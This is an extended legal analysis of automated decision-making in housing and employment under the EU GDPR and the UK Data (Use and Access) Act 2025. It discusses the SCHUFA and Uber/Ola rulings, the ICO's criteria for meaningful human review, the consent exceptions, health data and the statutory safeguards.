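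Boardman and Lölfing object to the facts the court relied on. In their experience, credit bureaus usually tell lenders by contract not to base a decision on the score alone, so they consider the judgment's premise "questionable". But a contract shows only what lenders promised, whereas the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what banks did. If banks refused nearly everyone with a low score, the other factors can rarely have mattered. CIPL (2024) argues, in a discussion paper on the judgment's implications for financial services, that courts should confine the judgment to its specific facts to avoid inconsistent results.

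Regulators have applied the SCHUFA ruling beyond SCHUFA itself. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited another credit bureau, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

German courts have been slower to change. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained in September 2026 that the civil courts were mostly defending their old position with new arguments. The following month, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges held that SCHUFA must explain how it rated and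 weighted each type of data if the score really decided whether a business would deal with someone. SCHUFA cannot refuse with only a general appeal to trade secrecy. The judges also criticised six regional appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. But they set aside the earlier judgments against SCHUFA, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score individually.

These rulings support Genicot's criticism, because whether someone can get an explanation depends on how heavily a bank relied on her score, and the bank knows far more about that than she does. Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only when it hurts") that the rulings set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue.

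The CJEU did not discuss workers, but Aza (2024), in *Scores as Decisions?*, considers the judgment significant for algorithmic decisions at work. Martinović (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and Algorithmic Management*, explains that Article 22 matters so much to ordinary employees because the EU's specific rules on algorithmic management cover platform work, such as food delivery through an app, but not traditional jobs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027 (Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*).

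### Legal and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. The ICO's examples include granting or refusing a public service or benefit, such as housing support, and imposing a fine. Dismissal is another, because it ends a contract.

A similarly significant effect is one with an impact equivalent to that of a legal effect on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. A private landlord's refusal usually falls into this category, because the applicant had no legal right to the flat. The ICO tells organisations that are unsure to consider the effect on interests including access to housing, employment opportunities, finances, health and reputation. An effect on one of these may be significant, but the list does not specify how large the effect must be.

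Dutch courts have had to decide which automated decisions are significant for drivers who find work through apps. According to Mike, the Amsterdam District Court looked in 2021 for effects that were "impactful, long-term or lasting". It held that Uber's automated allocation of rides did not meet this standard, because missing a ride had only a short-term economic effect. Temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber could reverse, did not meet it either. But the court prohibited the automated fines that Uber's competitor Ola imposed for poor performance, because these penalties altered drivers' contractual rights.

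Mike concludes from these cases that a system has no significant effect on someone when it merely fails to offer her an opportunity on one occasion. The effect becomes significant when the system makes a judgement about her, such as a penalty or a lower ranking, that determines what she can get in future. This distinction works well for rides and shifts, which come round again within hours, but badly for homes and permanent jobs. A refused applicant may have nothing on her record and be free to apply elsewhere, yet still have nowhere to live next month. The size of a single loss therefore has to count, as well as its effect on later opportunities.

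### Ten common cases

The table classifies ten outputs on the assumption that software produces them without meaningful human involvement.

| Output | Significant? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a rental application | Yes | Denies access to a home |
| Sending a rent arrears letter | Depends on the letter | A reminder changes little, but a formal notice can begin an eviction |
| Starting a possession claim | Yes | Asks a court to end the tenant's right to live there |
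| Setting a repair's priority | Depends on the fault and the tenant | A delay may be a nuisance or a danger to health |
| Flagging antisocial behaviour | Depends on its use | May lead to a warning or count against the tenant later |
| Rejecting a CV | Yes | Ends the applicant's chance of the job |
| Allocating shifts | One shift, seldom; a lasting pattern, yes | Losses of income accumulate |
| Setting a pay rate | Yes | Directly determines earnings |
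| Issuing a disciplinary warning | Usually | Can count towards dismissal |
| Dismissing an employee | Yes | Ends the contract and the income |

Messages about rent arrears range from a friendly text to a notice seeking possession, which a landlord in England normally has to serve before going to court. A policy that treats "arrears communications" as one category will be too strict for the text or too lax for the notice. The policy should instead identify the first message that has legal consequences or adds a charge to the tenant's account.

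An antisocial behaviour flag may simply prompt a housing officer to read the complaints. It is much more serious if the system automatically sends a warning or blocks the tenant from moving to another property. Even a flag with no immediate consequence can stay on file for years and influence officers who don't know how it arose.

The Italian authority looked beyond individual shift allocations. Mike reports that it found Deliveroo's ranking of riders to be an automated decision because the ranking determined who could book the busiest delivery slots. No single slot was decisive, but the ranking shaped riders' earnings over time. An employer is in a similar position if its rota software favours workers with high reliability scores, but not if the software rotates the unpopular shifts among everyone.

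The ICO considers it ADM when a factory's algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets their pay rate for every shift. In its example of a disciplinary warning, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue the warning. The ICO uses this example to illustrate human involvement and does not say whether a warning is significant. But a warning can make a later dismissal easier to justify, which is a good reason to count it as significant. *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, is similarly cautious, advising that careful human assessment must come before any warning or dismissal that follows from an automated alert.

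Dismissal is the clearest case of a significant decision in employment, and regulators do not limit it to people with employment contracts. *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) reports that Uber was fined €825 million over the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts.

### One output, two tenants

Suppose a landlord's software gives every report of a broken boiler the same priority, with a visit within five days. A wait of up to five days would be an inconvenience for a healthy adult who has an electric shower and reports the fault in June, but it could endanger the health of a newborn baby whose parent reports it in January.

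The ICO accepts that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for those at particular risk. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they are confident they can accurately identify who will be significantly affected.

Separating them is often difficult. The landlord may not know about the baby, and asking every tenant about illness and disability would mean collecting special category data, which the law protects more strictly. Records can also be out of date, so a tenant who became ill last month will look like a low-risk case. Extending the safeguards to everyone avoids these problems without necessarily requiring an officer to examine each boiler report before the software books a visit. The landlord could tell all tenants that software sets the priority, ask whether anything makes the repair urgent and let them reach someone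 who can change the date. But a landlord whose own policy requires a person to make every significant decision must either review all the reports or find a reliable way to identify the urgent ones.

### When an early step settles the outcome

Many systems only sort cases for staff to consider, and each step can look too minor to count as a decision. If Thirteen Group's arrears tool sends a tenant an automated message instead of assigning her an officer, the message itself does no harm. But she might have kept her home if an officer had noticed in March that her benefit claim had stalled. By September she may owe too much to catch up. Even if a manager then reviews the possession claim carefully, the earlier sorting has already allowed the debt to grow.

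In recruitment, an early screening step can decide most of the rejections. Suppose 200 people apply for one job, the software passes 40 applications to a recruiter, and she reads them all thoroughly before choosing one person. The software has rejected 160 of the 199 unsuccessful applicants, about 80%, without anyone reading their applications, yet the employer can truthfully say that a human made the hiring decision.

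Mike discusses two scholars, Binns and Veale, who argue that when a process has several stages, it is unclear at which stage the decision is made and whether to judge the stages' effects separately or together. Mike favours judging them together, partly because an organisation could otherwise avoid the law by splitting one large decision into many small ones. The CJEU had the same worry about splitting a decision between two companies.

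Outside housing, Austria's public employment service used a system called AMAS to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, gender, education and health, and to place them in three groups. Counsellors concentrated intensive help on the middle group and gave less to those with the poorest prospects. The data protection authority found the system unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed this on appeal because legislation provided a public interest justification. Mike argues that the classification was still significant because it determined how much support people received and left a lasting record. A landlord's arrears tool may have the same effect if it repeatedly sends the tenants with the most complicated problems to an automated service.

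However, a rule that counted every sorting step as a significant decision would be unworkable. Software that forwards a tenant's email about a leaking tap to the repairs team sorts her case without judging her or ruling out any outcome. A queue is also fairly harmless if an officer reaches everyone in it while there is still time to help. A triage step should count when it evaluates people and some of them will lose a home, a job or timely help before anyone looks at their case. To find such steps, an organisation can track the cases that drop out at each stage, which its staff may never see, as well as those that reach a reviewer.

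## What makes human involvement meaningful

A reviewer may approve whatever the software recommends without really considering the case, a practice known as rubber-stamping. When the House of Lords debated the bill that changed UK law on automated decisions, a minister said that unclear rules had led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement" (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). The ICO's draft impact assessment also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

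### The test in UK law

Since 5 February 2026, a decision in the UK has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which contains this wording, does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

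The preamble to the older law explained "solely" as "without any human intervention". On a literal reading, one click by an employee could exempt a decision from the rules. European regulators rejected that reading in guidelines that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes both texts.

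The 2025 Act sets an easier test for the intelligence services than for landlords and employers. An intelligence service's decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, a letting agent who clicked through fifty recommendations in ten minutes would have had an opportunity to influence each decision. Parliament chose different words for landlords and employers, which suggests that they must show somebody used the opportunity.

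In draft guidance, the ICO sets out what it thinks "meaningful" human involvement requires. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO expects a reviewer to meet five criteria:

1. She reviews the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
2. She is able to influence that outcome.
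3. She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
4. She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision she makes about a person. The organisation should also record her part in each decision. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the ICO now puts more emphasis on the capacity of the person involved.

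A process can meet all five criteria on paper and still fail them in practice. For example, a landlord's written procedure may require an officer to check each application before the refusal letter goes out. If the software has already offered the flat to somebody else by then, the check comes too late to help the applicant.

Recruitment software might let a recruiter add a comment to each application, for example that a two-year gap in a CV was due to illness. But her comments have no effect on who is shortlisted if the software draws up the shortlist from the scores alone and nobody reads the comments until the interviews.

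A job description can grant authority that is impractical to use. Suppose a letting agent can accept an applicant against the software's recommendation only with a code from a regional manager, who takes three days to reply. If flats in the area go within a day, the agent will soon stop asking. He will then have little more power to help an applicant than the company that told Mary Louis it could not override her score.

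An employer may have certificates showing that every reviewer completed a one-hour course run by the software's supplier. If the reviewers learned which buttons to press, but not that the call ratings do not account for how difficult each call was, they will not know when to distrust a rating.

Whether a reviewer considered the relevant data is the hardest of the five to verify, because it concerns what she pays attention to. The applicant's bank statements and references may be in a tab she never opens. If she relies on a summary written by the software, she is checking the software's conclusion against its own description of the evidence.

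### Involvement that does not count

The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement. Designers finish their work before the system makes a decision about a particular person, so they cannot change that person's outcome. Entering the data is not enough either. When a clerk types an applicant's income into a screening tool, the tool still makes the decision.

Spot checks are not enough because they miss some people's cases. If a manager looks at one refusal in twenty before the letters go out, 380 of 400 refused applicants will receive an automated decision that nobody considered. The checks are still worth doing because they may reveal a fault in the software.

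The ICO also requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In its example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits in real time, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, a landlord could still be making solely automated decisions if it only had a person available to review or override them, which is all that Thirteen Group's policy guarantees.

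The Act's structure supports the ICO's view on timing. The test concerns human involvement in taking the decision. The Act lists human intervention separately, as one of the safeguards an organisation must provide when it makes automated decisions. Its law enforcement rules also distinguish taking a decision from reconsidering it. A review on request can therefore help make an automated decision lawful, but the decision remains automated.

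### A lateness warning and a pay rate

The ICO considers human involvement meaningful when a manager reviews clocking-in data before issuing a lateness warning, but it treats setting factory pay rates from predicted productivity as solely automated.

Both employers use software to monitor their staff, but the manager makes a decision before the employee receives a warning, while nobody at the factory considers a worker's rate before it applies.

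In the warning example, though, the ICO says only that the manager reviewed the data, and a clocking-in record does not show why somebody was late. She may have checked only that the system had counted the late arrivals correctly before signing the warning. To meet the ICO's own criteria, she would have to be free not to issue a warning, and she would have to consider relevant facts such as a cancelled bus or a hospital appointment, which usually means asking the employee.

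Having a manager approve the rates would not be enough to solve the factory's problem. A manager can verify that someone was late, but predicted productivity is a forecast, and the ICO warns that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain fully or challenge. There are also too many decisions. If 300 workers each do five shifts a week, approving 1,500 rates at two minutes each would take the manager 50 hours a week. A manager could more realistically set each worker's rate every few months.

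### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's staff had really taken part in dismissing drivers. It ruled on three cases on the same day, all brought by drivers, mostly from Britain, against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, four drivers were contesting the loss of their Uber accounts, while six other Uber drivers and three Ola drivers wanted access to their data.

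Uber had told each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud, so they could no longer work through its app. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber described the decisions as final.

Uber denied that software had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said a program called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse the software's information and other facts to confirm or rule out fraud. The team worked in Kraków, and Uber said it investigated every case manually (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

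De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that a lower court had relied in 2021 on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two of its members had to agree before an account was deactivated.

The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reported; its barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. The court gave several reasons:

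- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.
- There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent.

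The court also found that Uber had profiled the drivers by using their data to evaluate their performance, reliability and behaviour.

The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Uber lost because it could not prove what its Kraków team had done, not because the court found that the team never read the files. Uber's written process required two reviewers to look beyond the software's output and allowed them to clear a driver, which would satisfy much of the ICO's list. The lower court accepted this description, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the team had followed the process for these drivers. An employer in the same position would need records of individual cases, which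 is presumably why the ICO asks organisations to keep them.

The other two cases concerned measures affecting drivers at work. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told TaxiPoint that the appeal court had classified several of these as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores". The lower court had thought the effect of missing a ride was too brief to be significant. The appeal court considered the cumulative effect, at least for pricing. It noted that Uber applied its system to every passenger and that the successive decisions determined what a driver could earn. In Ola's case, the lower court had already found in 2021 that deductions from a driver's earnings were automated decisions. Ekker said then that he knew of no earlier ruling that workers had been subject to automated decision-making, according to the UK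 Human Rights Blog (2021).

Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court held that refusing to provide any information was disproportionate. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), notes that the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregate level.

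Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It stressed that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Penalties and new claims against Uber

Uber did not give two of the drivers the information the court had ordered. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Personnel Today. Uber was still arguing that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

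In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million after a separate investigation. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention".

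These decisions therefore raised a simpler question than those in the 2023 case, where Uber at least said that two people had approved each dismissal. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant because drivers lost their income while blocked, whereas the Amsterdam District Court had held in 2021 that reversible suspensions were not.

Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. By October 2026 Uber had stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and there was no final judgment.

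A Dutch foundation, WIE International, has also begun a class action over how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber's system does both without human intervention. The claim covers drivers in seven countries, including the UK, since December 2020. Economists hired by the foundation preliminarily estimated that 66.7% of the British drivers in their data had lost income, an average of £5,337 a year. No court has yet tested these figures.

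### Four difficult reviewers

The cases below are invented. In each, the reviewer sees every file before the decision takes effect, so the timing is right.

The first reviewer agrees with the software 99% of the time. Suppose she handles 1,000 tenancy applications a year and overrules the software in ten. She caught every error if the software was wrong only about those ten, but missed at least 50 if it was wrong about 60. Her agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the rate alone cannot show whether her involvement is meaningful. That depends on whether she considers the relevant evidence in each file. A rate this high is still a good reason to investigate. In the SCHUFA case, the finding that banks refused loans in almost all low-scoring cases helped persuade the EU's highest court that the score itself was the decision.

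Another reviewer has full authority to reject the software's recommendation but only thirty seconds for each file. That is enough time to confirm that an applicant for a driving job has attached a licence, but not to read three months of bank statements and a landlord's reference, or to listen to any of the calls behind a worker's poor ratings. Her involvement is not meaningful for a tenancy refusal or a dismissal that depends on such evidence because, again, the relevant data does not get enough attention.

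A third reviewer has plenty of time but cannot see why an applicant's score is low. If she relies on the score, her involvement is not meaningful, because she does not understand the system well enough to recognise a mistake. The deciding criterion is training and understanding, but more training will not help if the supplier keeps the formula secret, as SafeRent did with its weights. The landlord could demand the main factors behind each score. It could also have her decide from the applicant's income, references and rental history, and rely little on the score. She could then make a meaningful decision without knowing how the software calculated it.

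The fourth reviewer reads every file carefully and understands the system, but her manager counts each override as an error in her appraisal. The deciding factor in her case is authority. Written policy gives her discretion that her employer punishes her for using, so the organisation cannot rely on her involvement as meaningful. A determined reviewer may override the software anyway, and her part in that decision is real, but her approvals remain doubtful because nobody can tell which ones she gave to protect her job. A manager can still ask for written reasons or discuss overrides that turned out badly without undermining her discretion, provided he examines mistaken approvals just as closely.

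### Judging by procedure or by effect

These cases raise a dispute about what the test should measure. On a procedural view, involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different decision. On the rival view, it is meaningful only if reviewers actually change outcomes.

The test in the European guidelines is largely procedural: whether the reviewer had the authority and competence to change the decision. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian ruling that took a similar approach. The court gave weight to training for advisers in making independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of the results, record-keeping, discussion of outcomes with the people affected and a right to independent review. An organisation can put all of these in place before it makes its first decision. They also suit a small employer that dismisses one person in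 five years and so cannot measure an override rate.

An organisation can easily write a good procedure and then ignore it. Shoosmiths points out that the old UK prohibition gave organisations an incentive to add human involvement to a process so that the prohibition would not apply. That incentive remains for decisions based on special category data, because the law still restricts them. An outsider can seldom tell whether a reviewer was paying attention, but a regulator can count how often the reviewer disagreed with the software.

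The ICO's draft has wording that supports both views. The ICO asks for the "ability to influence the outcome", which is procedural, but also for review at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome". Under a strict reading of the second phrase, a reviewer who studied a file for an hour and agreed with the software would not have been involved.

The Amsterdam court did not go that far. It criticised Uber for failing to explain how staff had influenced the decisions, which seems to require that human involvement affect the outcome. Yet it accepted that a human had intervened in the case of the driver whom Uber interviewed, even though Uber deactivated that driver's account too. The deciding factor was that somebody had heard the driver before the decision, when the driver's answers could still have changed it.

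Counting changed outcomes would also create a bad incentive. If a landlord had to show that reviewers overrode 5% of recommendations, the landlord could pass by reversing 50 of every 1,000 at random. More accurate software would make the target harder to meet honestly. Experiments on human reviewers also show that changing an outcome does not necessarily improve it.

A better test is whether the reviewer would have changed the decision if the file had contained good reason to. Procedures and outcomes are both evidence of whether she would have. Suppose a landlord's reviewers approve 1,000 refusals in a row, 100 of those applicants appeal, and 30 win because of documents that were in their files from the start. The reviewers probably did not read the documents, even if the procedure required it. If the successful appeals had all relied on new information, the 1,000 approvals would be much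 less suspicious.

Whether a court considers a decision solely automated also affects what people can find out about it. The Amsterdam court held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so the driver who had been interviewed did not get the order for information that the other three won. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam approach, if a court too readily accepts a reviewer's signature as proof of human involvement, the worker gets neither a proper review nor an explanation.

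## Prohibition and permission in data protection law

In the EU, a landlord or employer may make a significant decision that counts as solely automated only if one of three exceptions applies. In the UK, they can usually make such a decision as long as the person affected can find out about it and challenge it.

Both rules come from the GDPR. The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22 on automated decisions, when it left the EU, and Parliament replaced that article only in 2025.

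### The EU prohibition

Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition before the SCHUFA judgment held that it is, because the article is worded as a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. If it worked like the right to see one's own file, which has no effect until somebody uses it, a landlord could refuse applicants automatically until one of them objected. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) compare the two readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* and stress that the choice has far-reaching consequences for individuals and companies.

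Thomas Helbing argues for a prohibition, because companies could otherwise rely on people not knowing about the right or not enforcing it.

The GDPR's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* allows three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable protection for the person.
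3. The person has given explicit consent.

European regulators' guidelines interpret "necessary" in the first exception strictly, so an organisation must show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose effectively. As an example of necessity, the guidelines describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist unless software first removes the irrelevant ones. If "necessary" merely meant "convenient", the exception would leave little of the prohibition, because most of what landlords and employers decide about people concerns a contract.

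An employer with 20,000 applications has a good case that automated decisions are necessary, because one person would take about two years to read them all at ten minutes each. A landlord with 40 applicants for a flat does not, because an officer could read all the files in under seven hours. Automated dismissals are even harder to justify as necessary, since few employers dismiss so many people that a manager could not consider each one.

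The second exception seldom helps private landlords or employers, because they cannot authorise themselves. It mainly serves public bodies, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of its use.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

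### Consent from tenants and employees

The exception for explicit consent applies only if the person gives consent freely, so a tick box on a landlord's application form may not be enough. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if someone has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. The preamble also warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties.

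A rental applicant who must tick a consent box to submit the form can only agree or look for another home. An employee may be able to refuse, but she has reason to fear that her manager will hold it against her. European regulators therefore consider consent unsuitable for most uses of employees' data.

Consent can be valid if refusing does not disadvantage the person. Suppose a letting agent offers applicants a choice between an answer from software in two minutes and one from an officer within a day. Both use the same criteria, and the agent lets no flat until everyone has had an answer. Applicants then have a real choice, which they would not have if the officer took a week and the flats were let within hours.

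People can also withdraw their consent at any time, so an organisation that relies on consent must have a human process ready for people who withdraw it. The cost of that process reduces what the organisation saves by automating the remaining decisions.

### The UK permission

In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the UK reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The reform does not apply retroactively, so the old prohibition still governs a refusal that a landlord sent on 4 February 2026, the day before the change.

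The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four articles. Article 22A defines the terms, 22B restricts some automated decisions, 22C lists the safeguards and 22D gives ministers powers to adjust the rules.

A UK landlord no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the tenancy or that the applicant consented to it. The landlord still needs a lawful basis, meaning one of the general legal grounds for using personal data. A private landlord might rely on the applicant's request that it take steps towards a contract, or on its own legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the applicant's.

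The 2025 Act forbids ADM that relies wholly or partly on the lawful basis of "recognised legitimate interests". The Act created a list of these interests, such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. The ICO describes them as pre-approved purposes in the public interest, for which an organisation does not have to assess the effect on people's rights.

This restriction makes organisations consider their software's mistakes before they automate decisions. For example, a landlord might use software to reject anyone whose payslip looks forged. If the landlord justifies the check as crime prevention under the list of recognised legitimate interests, the software cannot refuse people by itself. If the landlord relies on ordinary legitimate interests, the software can do so, but the landlord must first consider the harm to applicants whose genuine payslips look odd.

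Decisions in a person's favour can also be ADM. Under the Act's rules for the police, a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse, but the rules for landlords and employers do not contain the word "adverse". If a landlord's software accepts strong applicants and sends all the others to an officer, the landlord is still making automated decisions about the people it accepts, and owes them the safeguards. If there is only one flat, automatically accepting one applicant also means rejecting the others.

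With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. This could remove some housing decisions from the rules or bring borderline ones in. Ministers can also add safeguards or specify when an organisation must provide them, but they cannot remove the four safeguards in Article 22C.

An organisation that breaches Article 22B or 22C risks the higher tier of UK fines, up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For now, organisations have to comply without final guidance, because the ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and in mid-November still listed the final version as forthcoming. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, recommends identifying every automated operation that could have a significant effect, documenting how human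 review works and watching for new regulations.

### Health data in housing and absence files

The UK kept a prohibition for special category data. Under Article 22B, an organisation cannot let software make a significant decision based "entirely or partly" on such data without meaningful human involvement, unless the organisation meets one of two conditions.

The first is explicit consent, which must cover all the personal data used in the decision. If an applicant consents to the use of her medical information but the software also uses a credit record without her consent, the landlord has not met this condition.

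Under the second condition, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or the law must require or authorise it. The organisation must also need the data for reasons of substantial public interest that UK legislation recognises.

Many employers will find the second part difficult. They usually hold sickness records because employment law gives them duties towards staff who are ill. Data protection law accepts this as a reason to hold the records, but treats it as a separate ground from substantial public interest. The Data Protection Act 2018 lists the public interest purposes. One that might seem useful to an employer, monitoring equality of opportunity, excludes decisions about particular individuals.

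Some UK employers assess absence with a formula called the Bradford factor:

B = S² × D

S is the number of separate absences in a year and D is the total number of days missed. Someone who takes ten days off after an operation scores 1² × 10 = 10. Someone who misses ten separate days because of migraines scores 10² × 10 = 1,000. A personnel system that issues a warning to anyone who scores above 200 will warn only the second worker, although both missed ten days.

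A record of sickness absence reveals something about a worker's health, even though the formula contains no diagnosis. If the system issued the warning by itself, it would be relying partly on special category data. If the warning was significant, the employer would then need to meet one of the two conditions, and would probably meet neither. The simplest solution is for a manager to consider the reasons for the absences before deciding whether to issue a warning.

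Housing files can include health data even if the landlord did not intend to collect it. A tenant may have asked for a ground-floor flat because she uses a wheelchair, or told a housing officer that she missed a payment while in hospital. An applicant's bank statements may show a disability benefit. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that data can be special category data even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. UK courts do not have to follow that judgment, but a landlord would be unwise to assume that only medical documents, such as a doctor's letter, contain health data.

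A landlord can avoid some of these problems by controlling what the software receives. If a scoring tool uses only the dates and amounts of rent payments, the landlord can show that a note about depression played no part in the score. This is much harder to show if a language model reads the whole file and recommends whether to begin possession proceedings.

Dismissal and eviction cases often involve illness, because illness causes absence and loss of income. The UK's permission to automate is therefore narrower for these decisions than it first appears. Landlords and employers have more freedom to automate decisions on ordinary applications, which are less likely to contain health data.

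### The four safeguards

If UK law allows an automated decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to provide four safeguards. These safeguards also apply to decisions a screening company makes on a landlord's behalf.

The organisation must tell people about the automated decisions it has made about them. A landlord could use the refusal email to tell an applicant that software refused her, which information counted against her and how to reach a person. She could not learn that software refused her from a privacy notice that the landlord "may use automated tools". If the landlord does not tell her, she might assume that an officer had read her application and that there was no point in asking for an officer to read it.

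The person must be able to make representations, which means giving her side. The Act does not say that the organisation must hear them before the decision takes effect, so an employer could issue a warning first and invite comments afterwards. How she can submit them also matters. Mary Louis's best evidence was two letters from landlords, which she could not have sent through a form limited to 200 characters.

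The person must be able to obtain **human intervention** from the controller, so a landlord cannot refer an applicant to the software supplier's help desk instead. The Act does not repeat the word "meaningful" here, although its police rules require meaningful involvement when a force reconsiders certain automated decisions. A landlord might argue from this omission that a quick look by a junior officer is enough, but if that officer had no power to change the result, it is difficult to see how the applicant could effectively use the fourth safeguard.

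The person must be able to contest the decision but has no right to a different result. The article also sets no deadline for an answer, which is a serious gap in housing because a landlord could let the flat to someone else before replying.

The EU GDPR requires the last three safeguards when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. Its rules on informing people are in other articles.

Human intervention after a decision takes much less staff time than human involvement before it. Suppose a landlord refuses 400 applicants a year. An officer who spent ten minutes on each file before the refusal would need about 67 hours. If software refuses them all and 5% ask for a person to review the decision, the officer has 20 cases, which take ten hours at half an hour each.

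Most of the saving comes from the 380 people who do not ask. Some would have lost anyway, but others may not have understood the email, or may have needed to spend the evening looking for another flat. A disciplinary warning or a notice to a tenant can take effect after the time for a challenge has passed, but a landlord will be reluctant to keep a flat empty for every refused applicant.

### What an organisation has to explain

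People cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing how the software reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU considered how much they are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

An Austrian court had held that Dun & Bradstreet failed to explain the check properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the company had since said enough. The customer disagreed, and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what an adequate explanation must contain.

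The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result.

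A good explanation might tell a refused rental applicant that her score was eight points below the minimum, that two late card payments lowered it most and that she would have passed without them. She could then check whether the payments were really late. A letter saying only that she "did not meet our criteria" would give her nothing to check.

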